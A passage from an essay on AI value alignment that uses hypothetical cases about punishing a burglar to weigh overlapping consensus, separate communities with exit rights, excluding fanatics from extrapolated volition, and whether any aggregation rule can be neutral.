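Public reason may also fail its own test. Franz Mang's *Public Reason Can Be Reasonably Rejected* (2017; abstract on PhilArchive) argues that people can reasonably disagree about public reason itself. This is a greater problem for a bargain among all of humanity than for a liberal democracy, because many of the parties have never lived in one and some don't want to.

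### Gabriel's search for shared principles

Gabriel looks for an "overlapping consensus", a set of principles that people with different values can each endorse for their own reasons. His main candidate is human rights. Some people support these rights because they think life is sacred, some because they see rights as part of a contract between citizens and the state, and some because rights reduce suffering.

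The consensus is strongest on protection from violence, which suggests it could support a ban on torturing prisoners, but it doesn't settle whether anyone deserves prison. People who disagree about desert might still agree on an outcome, as Ruth, Dora and Omar could on three years for the burglar.

Gabriel warns that people can agree on a word such as "justice" but mean very different things by it. Even the persecutor who wants unbelievers in prison could agree that an AI should "punish justly". Gabriel therefore asks that principles give concrete guidance and that people still endorse them after seeing them in practice. A designer could apply this by showing the delegates actual criminal sentences before they agree.

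He also considers a version of Rawls's veil that hides people's own moral beliefs from them. He expects they would rule out actions that benefit nobody, which seems to include deserved suffering with no further purpose. Ruth would object that the veil hides the belief that would make her disagree. But the people behind it would know they might turn out to be Ruth, the burglar, or someone wrongly convicted of his crime, so they might reasonably allow some punishment for its own sake but keep it mild.

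In later work, Gabriel argues that AI systems that help to run important public institutions must meet a standard of public justification and support citizens' rights. He has since put more weight on how people arrive at principles. *A Matter of Principle* (2025), a University of Oxford seminar abstract, proposes aligning AI with principles that result from fair processes. But a retributivist and a sceptic could still disagree about whether a process that excluded claims about desert was fair.

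### Separate communities with a right to leave

Perhaps people who disagree about what wrongdoers deserve don't need the same courts. With the many separate AI systems that Zhi-Xuan and colleagues favor, Ruth could live in a town that punishes burglars as they deserve, and Omar in one that only retrains them. Anyone who disliked a town's courts could move. Robert Nozick described a world of voluntary communities like this in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974).

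Ruth would lose something, because she thinks murderers deserve punishment wherever they are, and some murderers in Omar's town would never be punished. But people already tolerate losses like this. For example, Americans who think murderers deserve to die don't usually demand a say in Norway's courts.

The burglar is harder to accommodate. Suppose he robs Vera in Ruth's town and asks to move to Omar's the next morning. If the AI lets him go, Ruth's town can punish only people who are willing to stay and be punished. If the AI stops him, he loses his right to leave when he most needs it. Roman citizens on trial for their lives could once go into exile before the verdict, but this worked partly because exile was itself a severe loss. If the AI offered the burglar a comfortable new town, he would escape punishment, and Omar's town would fill up with burglars from other towns.

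The best repair is to let people leave at any time before they commit a crime but not between the crime and the end of the sentence. The burglar knew the town's laws and could have moved away last year, so the AI can hold him to those laws. This is reasonable for an adult who chose the town, but weaker for someone who was born there and committed a crime at 18, or who couldn't leave because he depended on his job and family.

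A right to leave that ends when someone commits a crime fails in the persecutor's town, where losing one's faith is a crime. A woman there has no reason to leave while she believes, and once she stops believing she is already guilty. To protect her, the right would have to continue after the alleged crime, but then Ruth's town could not stop its burglars from leaving. Some authority above both towns therefore has to decide which crimes suspend the right to leave, which brings back the dispute that separate towns were supposed to avoid.

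Gabriel raises similar problems with aligning AI to each society's own principles. Some societies have popular but oppressive practices, so he thinks AI may need constraints that hold everywhere. Advanced AI may also be a global technology that is hard to divide into local versions.

### Should a designer simply say that some aims are bad?

Cederborg tries to avoid judging the fanatics who want heretics tormented. *A problem with the most recently published version of CEV* denies that the outcome of his thought experiment is "objectively" bad. He says only that most people would want to avoid it. His consent rule also treats every individual alike.

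In an online discussion of the problem, one reader suggested that a designer could exclude the fanatics directly, on the grounds that their aims are objectively bad. He acknowledged that excluding people makes it harder to agree on what an AI should aim at and might start a war, but he thought fanatics were too unpopular for this to matter. He also doubted that anyone would still want eternal torture after reflection.

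Excluding people openly is honest, and the exclusion can be narrow. A designer who says "we are excluding people who want to torture heretics" doesn't also silence Ruth by accident, as the consent rule does. But the reader's practical argument works only against unpopular groups. It doesn't protect a small group with a good cause, as opponents of slavery once were, and it doesn't justify excluding retributivists, who are numerous almost everywhere.

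A participant in another discussion worried about the precedent, because every group can say that the world faces a moral catastrophe unless its values go into the AI. Each group would then have a strong incentive to seize control of the list. Another view in that discussion was that this confuses morality with power. On this view, designers include all humans because humans are the coalition that will decide what AI systems care about, and nobody has to show that each member's values are good.

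Arbital describes a fallback between judging aims and ignoring them. The AI first works out what everyone's idealized wishes would produce. Idealized versions of the project's contributors then approve or reject the result. If they reject it, the AI repeats the process without the parts of people's decision-making that would act without considering other people's wishes or welfare if given unchecked power. If they reject that result too, the AI shuts down.

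People whom this fallback excludes can't easily object, because if it is acceptable to use power without regard for others, the designers may use theirs to exclude them. This argument works well against Simon and the fanatics. It may also work against the persecutor, if he would never have consulted unbelievers when he was in power. The fallback would probably not exclude Ruth, since she would consult other people and cares about the welfare of most of them. A strict reading could still exclude her wish about the burglar, because she wants his welfare to fall. The contributors' veto is also hard to reconcile with Yudkowsky's principle that programmers deserve no larger vote than anyone else.

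### Can any rule be neutral?

The consent rule is neutral between people but not between their views, since it favors Omar's kind wish about the burglar over Ruth's retributive one.

Having no filter also favors some views over others. In the unfiltered parliament, people who wanted limitless suffering gained more influence than people who wanted proportionate punishment. *The Challenge of Value Alignment* (Gabriel and Ghazavi, 2021) argues that technology used on a large scale is never value neutral, because it always makes some outcomes more likely than others. It concludes that designers are responsible for those effects and should look beyond their own moral beliefs to values that many people endorse. Yudkowsky likewise says that handing decisions to humanity is still a decision.

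Even a modest rule about caution can favor one side. Yudkowsky thought that an AI should need less agreement to prevent something than to do it. This rule gives opponents of punishment an advantage if punishing the burglar counts as doing something, but it gives Ruth the advantage if releasing him does.

Since complete neutrality is impossible, a designer can at least ask whether the people who lose under a rule could see a good reason for it. An output limit does better than a filter by this standard. Ruth already thinks that punishment must stop somewhere. She also has her own reasons to want a limit, because courts convict innocent people and because people like Simon and Peter will use the language of desert. To accept a filter, she would have to agree that her view of justice should not count at all, and she rejects the usual reasons for that.

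She can also check whether an output limit is being followed. If the cap on burglary sentences is six years, anyone can see when a court exceeds it. But if an AI filters her wishes by analyzing her motives, she may never learn which wishes it discarded or whether it mistook her motives for Simon's.

A cap at imprisonment would not satisfy the woman who wants a child's murderer executed. But she can still argue for raising the cap, and in the meantime her view can influence every sentence below it. That influence depends on how high the cap is. If the designer forbade all suffering beyond what public safety requires, Ruth's arguments about desert could never affect a sentence, and she could fairly object that the cap excluded her view just as a filter would.
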